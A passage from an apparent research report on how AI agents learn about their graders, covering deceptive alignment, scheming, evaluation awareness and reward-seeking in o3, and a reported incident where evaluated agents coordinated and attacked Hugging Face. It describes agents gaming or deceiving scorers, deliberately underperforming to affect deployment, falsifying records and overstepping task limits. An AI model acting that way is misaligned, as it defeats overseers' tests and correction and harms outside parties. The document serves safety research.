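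The agent still wants readers at the end, as it did at the start. It has learned which posts attract them, and that change in its beliefs is enough to explain the whole escalation. The harm comes from a stated goal that did not include accuracy or calm.

In the trading experiments, once an agent started to drift, Arike and colleagues showed it news articles that praised the fund's new strategy. Menon and colleagues used similar messages. This praise could reinforce the drift. An agent that wants to please the fund's leaders could reasonably take it as confirmation that they prefer the new strategy. The praise also adds examples of the drifting behaviour, now apparently successful, to the context that the agent continues. The experiments did not separate these two effects.

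With fixed weights, any such change lasts only as long as the text that caused it. It can outlast the episode if the agent saves notes, if another agent takes over from its log, or if developers later train on the log. In that last case, the next model learns to imitate the drifting agent's actions, so its weights can encode behavior that began as a response to a few emails and never earned a reward.

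## What do observations teach an agent about how it is scored?

An agent may never see its scorer, but much of what it reads depends on how the developers plan to grade the work. The instructions, visible tests and replies to earlier submissions are evidence about what earns a high score.

### Inferring the hidden tests

Suppose that before opening any files, the billing agent thinks its scorer is equally likely to run only the twelve visible tests or to also run hidden tests with other amounts. At turn 4 it reads in the README that release checks are kept in a separate repository. If that sentence is ten times as common in projects with hidden tests as in projects without them, the probability of hidden tests rises from 50 to 91 per cent.

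The wording of the task can raise the probability further. If the instructions ask for shares that add up "for any amount", and such wording is three times as common when the scorer tries many amounts as when it doesn't, the probability rises to about 97 per cent. The assertion that failed at turn 3, `assert 999 == 1000`, compares the total with the bill, so the agent might expect the hidden tests to check totals too.

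Suppose the agent may submit several times during the episode and sees whether each submission passes. Its first submission, a special case for 1000 cents, fails even though it passes all twelve visible tests. That would hardly ever happen if the scorer ran only those tests. The agent's general repair then passes, even though it divides 1001 cents into 335, 333 and 333. This is evidence that the scorer does not check whether one person pays two cents more than the others, although the customers might care. So an agent that sees which submissions pass can also learn where the score differs from what people want.

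Four pass-or-fail replies can distinguish at most sixteen possible scorers. A single sentence describing the release checks could distinguish many more.

Unless it keeps notes, the agent carries these lessons to later episodes only in its weights. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even an agent with quite modest abilities can learn this way gradually, because each small piece of information about the objective raises the score by itself. A more capable agent could also work out its situation from its environment. In their example, an agent that forecasts technology shares receives data on current AI, and might learn about itself from that data. A coding agent that repairs reinforcement learning software would be in a similar position.

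Terminal output can easily show an agent that hidden tests use awkward amounts, but it seldom shows that the test results will change the agent's weights, or when training will end.

### Reasoning about graders in OpenAI's o3

Language models seem to learn about their scorers during reinforcement learning. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a part of its training that rewarded capabilities and came before any safety training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of a task. For example, in one impossible coding task, the model reasoned about whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its answer.

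The best-known figure is for *evaluation awareness*, a narrower behaviour in which the model writes that it is probably being tested for alignment. In September 2025, Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent over the course of training. They gave the checkpoints scenarios with an incentive to misbehave, such as one where the model could falsify records to avoid a penalty. The model had not trained on alignment scenarios, so it must have carried the behaviour over from other tasks or earlier training. It never made such remarks on capability tests, although its broader reasoning about grading increased there as well.

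In the scenario about falsifying records, reasoning about oversight became more common while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain the trend. Incentives mattered more than length. In another scenario, the instructions stated that the model was being evaluated and that a score above a threshold would prevent its deployment. Reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly over training in that version, but not in the version where a score *below* the threshold would prevent deployment.

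These figures count only what the model wrote. An earlier checkpoint might have had the same suspicion without mentioning it, and a model can also be wrong about what its environment rewards. More importantly, the knowledge did not consistently change the model's behavior. In a scenario where the model could lie to a safety board about wanting power, it reasoned about a growing range of things that might earn reward, but its rate of misaligned actions did not change significantly overall.

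### Three places for the same knowledge

An agent that performs almost perfectly on varied tasks must contain, or be able to find, much information about its training objective. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish three end states by how that information relates to the agent's goal.

| End state | The billing agent's goal | What the README contributes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internalized objective | Repairs that meet the standard its weights already contain | Help with planning |
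| Goal that points to a model of the objective | Whatever its scorer measures | The content of its aim |
| Objective served only as a means | For example, wide deployment | Advice on how to earn the score |

Hubinger and colleagues call the first two outcomes robust alignment and the third deceptive alignment. They use "robust alignment" to mean alignment with the training objective, so if the hidden tests reward the wrong way of rounding, an agent with either of the first two outcomes will round wrongly.

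If training favours compact solutions, it favours looking up the objective over internalizing it. Suppose an agent trains on 200 projects, each with its own rounding policy that takes 75 bits to state. Internalizing all the policies takes 15,000 bits, while an agent that reads each one in the project files needs only a short rule. But the saving is the same whether the agent follows the policy for its own sake, which is harmless, or only to earn the score, which is dangerous, so it does not favour the harmless motive over the dangerous one.

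Hubinger and colleagues think the order of events favours deceptive alignment. An agent must have a model of the objective before its goal can point to that model. But once it has the model, it is likely to become deceptive if it also meets the other conditions for deceptive alignment. It then already behaves as the objective requires, so redirecting its goal would do little to improve its performance in training.

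A race between learning about the objective and correcting the goal can be written as a simple equation. Let g be the remaining distance between the agent's goal and the training objective, starting at 1. Let m be the share of attempts in which the agent loses reward by pursuing its own goal. Suppose the agent wants to avoid correction, so that m falls at rate a as it learns what the scorer measures, and that its remaining mistakes correct the goal at rate b:

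m = e^(−at) and dg/dt = −b · m · g

However long training lasts, the distance never falls below

g = e^(−b/a)

If correction and learning are equally fast, 37 per cent of the distance remains. If richer observations double the speed of learning, 61 per cent remains. An agent that has no interest in avoiding correction keeps pursuing its goal after it understands the scorer, so learning about the scorer does not reduce m, and training can continue to correct the goal wherever it lowers reward. In this model, which is an illustration and not an estimate, better knowledge of the scorer protects a wrong goal only if the agent already has a reason to protect it.

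Hubinger and colleagues describe the same difference in words. An agent still faces some pressure to change if it tries to serve both its own goal and the training objective, or if it misjudges when to pursue its own goal. An agent that concentrates entirely on scoring well makes neither mistake, so its goal has little influence on its outputs and becomes "crystallized", apart from random drift and any pressure towards simpler or faster computation. They also argue that a goal fixed this way is probably wrong, because many more goals fit the training data by accident than by being right. This last step is the weakest, because the number of possible goals determines their probabilities only if training finds them about equally easily.

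The later history of o3 suggests how hard it is to tell which end state training produces. The table compares a late checkpoint from capabilities training with the released model, which had also had alignment training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give no rate of misaligned actions for the coding task.

| Scenario | Reasoning about grading or oversight | Misaligned actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | – |
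| Falsifying records | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| High score prevents deployment | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

Alignment training may have changed o3's motives in the scenario about records. It may also have taught the model to stop writing about graders, or changed what it expects them to reward. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they cannot yet distinguish a real change of motive from a failure to verbalize. They add that it might be easier for a model to adjust what it expects graders to reward than to learn to reason from the motives its developers intended.

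### What deceptive alignment requires

Knowledge of the scorer is only part of what deceptive alignment needs. Hubinger and colleagues state three conditions:

1. The agent has a goal that extends across parameter updates, which are the changes training makes to its weights.
2. The agent can model the fact that training selects it for a particular objective, and has some model of that objective.
3. The agent expects the threat of modification to go away eventually, because training ends or because of something the agent does.

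Without the first condition, the agent has no reason to influence what later versions of itself do, so it always pursues its goal immediately. Without the second, it sees no connection between how it acts now and its future. Without the third, it gains nothing by waiting.

Rich observations help most with the second condition. The agent learns about its objective from the README, the tests and the replies to its submissions. It also needs to understand that it will be changed if it performs badly, but it does not need to know about gradient descent or the company that runs it.

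Observations help less with the third condition, that the agent expects the pressure to modify it to end. No training episode can show the agent what happens after training, so it would have to infer that the pressure will end or start out expecting that it might. Files about releasing a model to customers could support that inference. The expectation doesn't have to be true, since an agent that wrongly believes modification will end has the same reason to wait.

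The first condition is different because information alone does not satisfy it. Hubinger and colleagues' grid example, in which an agent wants to reach corner B but training corrects it towards corner A, shows why. Training covers the first two of five episodes, and one visit to B during training ends all later visits. Suppose the agent cannot tell which episode it is in, and goes to B with probability p each time. The expected number of visits is

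p + p(1 − p) + 3p(1 − p)²

The terms cover the first training episode, the second, and the three episodes after training. The sum is greatest at p = 5/9 (about 0.56), which gives 1.13 visits. Hubinger and colleagues give 0.61 as the best probability, which produces almost the same number of visits. The table compares this agent with one that cares only about the current episode.

| Agent's goal | Visits to B if it cannot identify the episode | Visits to B if it can |
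| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach B in as many episodes as possible | 1.13 | 3 |
| Reach B in the current episode | 1 | 1 |

For the first agent, observations that reveal when training ends are worth almost two visits. They are worth nothing to the second, which has no reason to wait. It goes to B immediately, whatever it knows about the training schedule, and training corrects it.

Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear when training would encourage a goal that extends across updates. They think the most plausible case is a set-up where performing well requires such a goal, for example because actions in one episode permanently affect the next. Suppose the billing repository keeps its files between episodes, and a careless repair today makes tomorrow's task harder. If the training algorithm counts tomorrow's score towards today's actions, it rewards planning for tomorrow. If the repository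 resets each time, training does not reward such planning, however much text the terminal prints. Text could still affect the agent's aims by giving it a character to imitate, but the agent would then be copying an aim rather than inferring one from facts about its scorer.

### Where a longer-range goal could come from

How far ahead a goal must reach to count as beyond-episode depends on what counts as an episode. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) distinguishes the *intuitive episode*, the unit that developers would naturally pick out, from the *incentivized episode*, the period over which training pressures the agent to improve results. In the persistent repository, the intuitive episode is one repair, but the incentivized episode includes later repairs if training uses their scores to reward today's actions. Training may therefore reward a goal that developers would consider beyond-episode.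 An agent trained on month-long projects could also learn to plan a month ahead without a beyond-episode goal.

Carlsmith studies *scheming*, in which an AI performs well in training to gain power later. He worries that if good performance is an effective way to gain power, a very wide variety of goals would motivate an AI to perform well. He considers two sources of goals that extend beyond the incentivized episode.

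A *training-game-independent* goal arises for reasons unrelated to its usefulness for scheming. For example, the billing agent might learn to want working billing libraries, with no time limit. Nothing in the log requires the limit "until my tests have run", because the same repair serves the goal with or without it. Observations neither create nor remove the goal's lack of a time limit. If the agent later learns how training works, it might realise that a high score now would let it protect more libraries in future.

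A *training-game-dependent* goal arises because it makes the agent try hard to score well. If the agent puts little effort into awkward cases, a small change to its weights that made it care about its future influence could lead it to check those cases more carefully, and training would then reinforce the change. But caring about the future improves the score only if the agent already understands that scoring well affects its future. Rich observations could therefore contribute to such a goal indirectly, by teaching the agent this, even though they do not specify the goal.

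The second route is more speculative. Gradient descent would have to reach a long-range goal more easily than the many other changes that could improve the agent's effort, such as a stronger wish to produce correct code. Carlsmith also discusses adversarial training as a way to counter beyond-episode goals. Developers could, for instance, give the billing agent chances to sacrifice its current score for a lasting effect on the library, and training would make it less likely to take them. But an agent that recognised the offer as a test could decline it without giving up the goal, so this training seems most useful before the agent understands how it is trained.

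The case for optimism also depends on what the agent learns first. David Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* (2023), argues that deceptive alignment is very unlikely to emerge in transformative AI without special circumstances. On this view, a pretrained language model already understands ideas such as following instructions within ethical limits when reinforcement learning begins, so training can make that its goal. If the model adopts this intended goal before it has long-range aims and understands its own training, it has no conflicting goal to protect when it learns how it is scored.

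This is a good objection to treating the grid agent as typical. That agent starts with a fixed wrong goal and full knowledge of the rules, whereas a language model starts with many human concepts and perhaps no settled goal. In Wheaton's sequence, g would be close to 0 before anything caused m to fall.

However, a model that understands the intended goal early may still not adopt it. Pretraining text also explains tests, grades, incentives and reinforcement learning, so the model may understand "get a high score" just as early. Which concept becomes the goal then depends on the rewards and on which is easier to instil through training. Wheaton's figure of less than 1 per cent requires a lot of confidence about the order of these developments, and evidence about reasoning in current models does not measure that order directly.

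### From knowing the grader to following it

Knowing what a scorer measures, wanting a high score, and having a goal that extends beyond the episode can all lead to the same repair, but they lead to different behavior when circumstances change. Suppose three billing agents know the same amount about the hidden tests.

| New information | Agent that wants correct bills | Agent that wants a high score | Agent that wants wide deployment later |
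| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The tests require a wrong rounding rule | Keeps the right rule | Uses the wrong rule | Uses the wrong rule if that helps its deployment |
| A perfect score will prevent deployment | Still aims for correct bills | Still aims for a perfect score | Makes a deliberate mistake |

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that resembles the first row. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. They trained two copies of the same model, each to predict about 20 million tokens of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing tasks regardless of the consequences, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped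 these preferences.

The researchers tried to limit the documents to what graders and others prefer, and avoided describing AI systems acting on those preferences. This removes much of the ambiguity in Hu and colleagues' experiment, where the documents changed claims about the environment and about Claude's character at the same time. The documents also give the grader and leadership conflicting preferences, because in preliminary tests with only one set of preferences, models inferred that if one authority wanted something, the others probably did too.

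Both copies then received a coding task that they could not finish without a restricted tool, and they had to promise a supervisor not to use it. The researchers repeated this with an early and a late checkpoint from o3's capabilities training.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
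| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The two checkpoints received the same kind of information about graders, but the late one acted on it far more. In a companion experiment with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, models increasingly followed the grader over users, leadership or an invented EU law as training progressed. Their preferences changed comparatively little when the conflict did not involve the grader, which is evidence against a general improvement in absorbing documents. Continued reinforcement learning seems to have made beliefs about the grader in particular more important to what the model did.

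To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of another model, each to please a known authority (users, graders or leadership). On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified the favoured authority each time. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had also trained a version of a model to exploit its graders. That version responded much more strongly to the graders' supposed preferences in coding style, with an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, reports a much smaller change in a second model, Kimi K2.5, which Redwood also judged to have learned less strongly to exploit its graders.

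The measurement has limits. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced broken promises well below the original rate, perhaps because they made honesty more prominent. The results apply only to the tasks tested, and the upward trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. Højmark and colleagues say they do not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect another goal. Either model would break the promise, so the 87 per cent figure is evidence of score-seeking but not of a beyond-episode goal.

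The o3 scenario in which a high score prevents deployment comes closer to testing for such a goal, since it resembles the second row of the table of billing agents. The released model deliberately underperformed in some of those tests, and misaligned actions there reached 10.8 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say this behaviour appeared at least partly motivated by the consequences for deployment or by restrictions on the model's capabilities, and persisted under many variations of the scenario. Deployment comes after the test, so a concern about it extends beyond the immediate score. But the prompt introduced that consequence, and the model may have concluded that it was meant to avoid it. A preference that appears when a prompt mentions deployment is weaker evidence of such a goal than one that affects behaviour across many unrelated tasks.

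### What motivated the agents in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cyber-security evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work separately, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI gave outside investigators access to the agents' records, including their written reasoning. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes the investigators' findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

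The investigators had AI analysts label the reasons that 100 agents expressed for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

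Understanding or reaching the scorer was the main motive for around 60 agents, and finding solutions or earlier records was the main motive for roughly 30. METR did not have time to check the labels carefully, and says the two main motives were often hard to tell apart. The numbers are therefore uncertain, but a motive found in 97 out of 100 agents would probably still be common if a fair number of the labels were wrong.

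Observations contributed to this interest in the scorer. Many of the agents learned, from failed attempts and from studying the software, that their tasks could not be solved in the intended way. They had also read the paper that introduced the benchmark, and concluded from it that the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer and reject one obtained by other means. They spent much of several days' work trying to satisfy or deceive such a scorer, but OpenAI was not using that check, and according to METR the agents could have earned full marks with answers they had already worked out.

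The agents' beliefs about the scorer can explain that effort, but the real scorer cannot. This fits the account of reward-seeking as behavior that depends on beliefs about the grader. It also shows that an agent can read a lot about its scorer and still be wrong on the most important point.

A simple desire for a high score does not explain everything the agents did. Some took part in experiments that would probably ruin their own task but could produce information for the others. One of them noted that it would not see the results after its run ended and described taking part as altruistic. Such an agent was, in a literal sense, aiming at an outcome beyond its own episode.

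That is still far from the goal that deceptive alignment requires. Several of these agents thought they had already lost their chance to pass, and one reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Others were under pressure from fellow agents to keep a promise. A researcher also observed that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they treated other agents' requests as instructions. They mostly hoped to help other agents in the same evaluation pass, and METR does not report that they were trying to protect a goal from future training. When agents discussed altering their own records, the reasoning METR saw was always about tricking the automated scorer, not humans.

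The investigation did not cover how training produced these motives. It found that agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this very rarely limited what they did. They could state what their instructions allowed, but most acted on what they thought would satisfy the scorer.

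## Can an agent's beliefs and goals be told apart?

The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin seems to have had the wrong goal, but it might have wanted the coin and falsely believed that coins are always at the right-hand end. Better information may be enough to fix a false belief, but an agent with the wrong goal would use that information to pursue the wrong goal.

### Running past a visible coin

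An agent that wants coins and sees one nearby should take it, whatever it believes about where coins usually are. Running past a visible coin is evidence against explaining the agent's behaviour by a false belief about location, but only if the agent recognised the coin. Langosco and colleagues suggest in their introduction that such an agent "might not recognize the coin" in a new position. Every coin in training lay next to a wall, so the network could have learned to detect only a coin beside a wall. When the researchers mapped which parts of the picture most affected the critic's estimate, the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin.

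Suppose that three explanations are equally likely before the test. With invented chances for each, Bayes' rule gives:

| Explanation | Chance of running past the coin | Probability after it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wants to reach the right-hand end | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Wants the coin and recognises it anywhere | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Wants the coin but recognises it only beside a wall | 0.90 | 0.49 |

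The test nearly rules out one kind of coin-seeker but does not distinguish the other kind from an agent with the wrong goal. The experiment with the permeable end wall does not distinguish them either, because an agent that wanted a coin and believed it was further right would also have kept running.

A better test is to change what the agent believes and see whether its behaviour changes to match. A person who wants coins will go left on learning that the coins are now on the left. This test doesn't work on the CoinRun agent, because it was a feedforward network and couldn't remember in one level what it had observed in another. Only further training could correct its "belief" about coins, and further training is also how one would correct its goal. For this agent, there may be no real difference between having a false belief and having the wrong goal.

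Agents based on language models can take the test. Højmark and colleagues ran a similar one by training copies of a model on conflicting documents about what graders reward. The late o3 checkpoint's behaviour followed the documents, which suggests its goal was the graders' approval. But that conclusion assumes the documents changed the model's beliefs and not its preferences.

Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test of whether an agent has a goal. It compares how well two kinds of hypothesis predict the agent's path, one in which the agent pursues some reward and one in which it follows a fixed rule without a goal. In a small grid, a policy that reliably went to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while one that had memorised a single route and then got lost had a probability of 0.07. The test therefore distinguishes a wrong goal from incompetence.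 However, it has to assume how an agent with a given reward would behave, commonly that the agent is more likely to take paths with more reward. Under that assumption, an agent that competently searched for a coin in the wrong place would look like an agent whose goal was to be in that place.

### Any goal fits some planner

This problem affects every attempt to infer goals from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied it for human preferences in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, but their argument applies to any policy. They treat an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a *planner* that turns R into behaviour. The planner includes all the agent's reasoning, biases and mistakes. A pair is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

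For any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces π. The five-square row from earlier shows how different the compatible pairs of planner and reward function can be. The table gives five explanations of an agent that always moves left.

| Planner | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Finds the best plan | L: 1 for each move that ends in square 1 |
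| Finds the best plan on a map with left and right reversed | R: 1 for each move that ends in square 5 |
| Finds the worst plan | −1 for each move that ends in square 1 |
| Takes the move with the highest immediate reward | 1 for moving left |
| Moves left whatever the reward | 0 everywhere |

The second row is the false-belief reading of CoinRun. The third is the most awkward, because in it the agent wants to avoid square 1 and consistently fails. In general, if (p, R) is compatible with a policy, so is (−p, −R), where −p responds to any reward as p would respond to the negative of that reward.

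More observation does not necessarily reveal an agent's goals. If observers know that an agent acts optimally, they can in principle identify its reward, up to harmless rescaling, by watching it in environments with every possible set of transition rules. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this is no longer guaranteed when the agent's rationality is unknown, even if observers know its whole policy and the environment perfectly.

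One might hope that the sensible explanation is at least the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a description of something. Any compatible pair produces the policy in one step, so K(π) can exceed K(p, R) by only a small constant. But a short program can also turn the policy into a degenerate pair, such as "moves like this whatever the reward". So the degenerate pair's complexity is at most

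K(p, R) + c

for every compatible pair (p, R), where c depends on the programming language and is small if the language is a reasonable one. Simplicity can never favour the sensible explanation by more than c. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that it favours the degenerate ones in the human case, since a realistic account of human biases is very complicated. They support this last claim with informal arguments and state it as a conjecture.

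Yet people constantly judge each other's motives, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share *normative assumptions*, such as what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which they did not get from observation alone. Similar assumptions are reasonable for trained agents. For example, if a coding agent reliably writes working software, it would be strange to explain this by saying that it is trying to break the software and consistently failing.

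The result also matters less for predicting what an agent will do than for acting on its behalf. An assistant acting for someone needs to know whether that person loves square 1 or hates it. But developers who knew a coding agent's entire policy could predict what it would do in every situation without knowing what it wanted. In practice they see a small sample of its behaviour and infer beliefs and goals to predict the rest, so their predictions depend on the assumptions behind those inferences. For example, an agent that wants the coin and has a false belief will go left once that belief is corrected, while an agent that wants the right-hand end won't.

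### Rational agents whose beliefs and desires trade places

Some ambiguity remains even if the agent is perfectly rational. It appears in a version of decision theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey devised and the mathematician Ethan Bolker axiomatized. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains how it differs from the versions economists usually use. Most theories attach utilities to final outcomes and probabilities to states of the world. Jeffrey's theory gives every proposition both a probability P and a utility V, including propositions about what the agent itself does. If X and Y cannot both be true, the utility of "X or Y" is the average of their utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

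V(X or Y) = [P(X)V(X) + P(Y)V(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)]

In *Probability Is Real, and Value Is Complex*, Abram Demski gives a geometrical account of what follows. Let Q(X) = P(X)V(X). For propositions that exclude each other, both P and Q simply add up, so one can plot each proposition as an arrow with coordinates (P, Q). Its utility is the arrow's slope. Mixing the coordinates gives new arrows that also add up:

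P′ = dP + cQ and Q′ = bP + aQ

The new utility is therefore

V′ = Q′/P′ = (aV + b) / (cV + d)

The transformation preserves every preference if ad − bc is positive and cV + d is positive for every proposition. For two propositions with utilities V and W, the difference between the new utilities is

V′ − W′ = (ad − bc)(V − W) / [(cV + d)(cW + d)]

which has the same sign as V − W. The new probabilities may need rescaling so that they add up to 1, but this does not affect the utilities. Ordinary decision theory allows only the case c = 0, which changes the scale and zero point of utility and leaves probabilities alone.

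Demski's example is a traveller at a fork who might be in either of two worlds. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right one to bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left one to a swamp. Rotating the arrows by 30 degrees (a = d = 0.866, b = 0.5 and c = −0.5) gives a second traveller:

| World and path | Probability | Utility | New probability | New utility |
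| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left World, left path | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.11 | 3.73 |
| Left World, right path | 0.25 | −1.0 | 0.39 | −0.27 |
| Right World, left path | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Right World, right path | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.51 |

Both travellers go left, but they have very different beliefs. The first gives the left path a utility of 0.25 and the right path −0.25, while the second gives them 0.97 and 0.29. The first thinks the choice of path reveals nothing about the world, while the second thinks going left makes Right World 75 per cent likely. The second also cares much more about what happens in Left World, where the gap in utility between the paths is 4, compared with 2 for the first. In Right World, the gap is 1 for the first and 1.45 for the second, although Demski's text gives 0.9.

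This ambiguity is much milder than Armstrong and Mindermann's. It can't reverse a preference, and probabilities must stay positive, which limits how far one can rotate the arrows. Bolker explains in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* that the probabilities are sometimes unique, so the fractional transformations don't arise in those cases. According to a comment on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, unbounded utilities restore uniqueness, and so do direct judgments about which of two propositions is more probable.

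The second traveller's beliefs are also odd, because choosing a path should not reveal which world one is in. We can rule out such beliefs by requiring that beliefs about the world be independent of the choice. Other decision theories reach a similar result by requiring agents to compare arbitrary gambles. Broome objects that some of these gambles are impossible, such as one in which a coin toss determines tomorrow's weather.

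Developers can create many gambles that would be impossible in ordinary life, and they can check an agent's predictions directly. For instance, ECHO-trained agents assign probabilities to terminal output, which developers can compare with what the terminal prints. If the same probabilities guide the agent's choices, they rule out most alternative versions of its beliefs. But that condition is also an assumption, because a network that predicts text accurately in one part of its context might rely on different estimates when it acts.

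### What a capable agent must know about its world

There is a more encouraging result for world models. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that anyone can recover an approximate transition table from the policy of a sufficiently general agent, without looking inside it. The agent takes a goal as an input, such as "reach this state, then that one". A goal's depth n is the number of steps in the longest such sequence. For every goal up to that depth, the agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the best achievable probability. If P is the true probability of some transition, the recovered estimate P̂ satisfies

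|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.068 for goals of depth 101 and 0.0068 for goals of depth 10,001. An agent that can complete long sequences must therefore have an accurate world model, even if it fails quite often.

In the proof, the agent faces choices that amount to bets. Suppose that moving right from square 3 works with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. The agent must try the move ten times, and its first action commits it to meeting its goal with either at most k successes or more than k. When k is 6, "more than 6" has a 65 per cent chance, so an optimal agent picks that. When k is 7, "at most 7" has a 62 per cent chance, so the agent switches. The value of k at which it switches shows that the probability is about 0.7.

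The theorem assumes a deterministic policy and an environment with a finite number of states, fixed transition probabilities and at least two actions, in which the agent can see the whole state and get from any state to any other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to stochastic policies, if δ is below one half, and to partially observed environments. This brings the result closer to a coding agent that samples its commands and never sees the hidden tests. But a terminal still breaks the assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other if, for example, the agent can delete the only copy of a file.

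In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate world model even though their agents failed completely at some goals. Recovery seems to depend more on good average performance than on a guarantee for every goal. It does require goals with several steps, because they prove that the policy of an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes need not contain any information about the transition probabilities.

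This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann because Richens and colleagues start from a known goal. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model, and Richens and colleagues derive a world model from a policy and its goals. Someone who has only the policy lacks both the world model and the goal. Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent is competent at the goals it receives, which excludes the planner that always finds the worst plan.

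The method may recover very little from an agent with a single fixed goal. An agent that wants to be in square 1 should always move left, whether its moves work 70 or 99 per cent of the time, so we cannot tell from its behaviour which figure is right. The agent must face different goals before its choices depend on such details.

Language-model agents receive different goals as instructions. Developers could therefore vary the instructions to find out what the agent knows, then infer its own goals from its choices in unsupervised or conflicting situations. This would work only if the agent used the same knowledge in both cases and was actually trying to follow the varied instructions. The theorem covers only the goals the agent is given, not a goal it might already have. The recovered world model would be equally useful for any goal, like the exploration records in Jin and colleagues' theorem.

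### What a goal points to

Hubinger and colleagues describe one end state of training in which the agent's goal points to its model of the training objective. Critics have asked what this could mean. The training objective scores whole networks by their outputs, whereas an agent's goal ranks outcomes or plans as the agent represents them. Because these are different kinds of things, it isn't obvious how they could agree or how training could adjust one towards the other.

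The usual reply is that two robots with different controls still affect the same world, so their aims can conflict if one wants to fill a warehouse and the other wants to empty it. We can compare their goals by translating each into a ranking of the warehouse's states. This seems right, but whether the goals agree then depends on the translation, and a translation that works for all the states seen in training may not work for new ones.

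It is also unclear when a goal points to a representation and when it contains one. Suppose a network has 10 billion bits of weights, and flipping a particular 100 of them would completely change its aim but leave it equally capable. Those 100 bits look like a pointer that selects one concept from a large world model. However, an agent that had internalized the objective might have a similar structure, since it too would build its goal from concepts it already had.

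Behaviour offers a clearer distinction. If the billing agents compared earlier learn that the tests require a different rounding rule, an agent whose goal refers to the scorer should change its work, but one that has internalized a particular rule should not. A deceptive agent might also change its work.

Concepts can also change after a goal has come to depend on them. Peter de Blanc discussed this in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent's *ontology* is the set of states and objects it uses to model the world. If the agent replaces its ontology with a better one, a goal expressed in the old terms may no longer be well defined. De Blanc suggested translating the goal with a mapping between old and new states that preserves, as far as possible, how actions lead from one state to another.

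Suppose an agent in the five-square row wants to be in square 1, and a better sensor reveals that square 1 is two rooms. Moving right from either room leads to square 2. A mapping that preserves the effects of actions would treat both rooms as square 1, so the agent could be satisfied with either. But if the developers wanted the agent there because one room has a charging socket, the agent could satisfy the mapped goal without reaching the socket.

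The billing agent would have the same problem with its first refund. Its repair divides a bill of 1000 cents into 334, 333 and 333. For a refund of 1000 cents, the same code gives −332, −334 and −334. The shares still add up, but the customer who paid the extra cent gets back two cents less than she paid. The code is correct if the agent's aim was "shares that add up to the bill", but wrong if it was "no customer loses money through rounding". Training without refunds might never have required the agent to distinguish between those aims.

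The agent can learn from the output that its idea of a correct bill covers two different things, but not which one to pursue. Whether its goal then changes depends on how it was already disposed to settle such cases. If it would reliably have chosen the customers' interests, it seems fair to say that serving them was its goal all along. If its choice depends on which log it reads first, the goal was indeterminate and the observation helped determine it. So observations can affect what an agent aims at without contradicting its old aim, and the agent may not refine a concept the way its developers would.

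### Looking for goals inside networks

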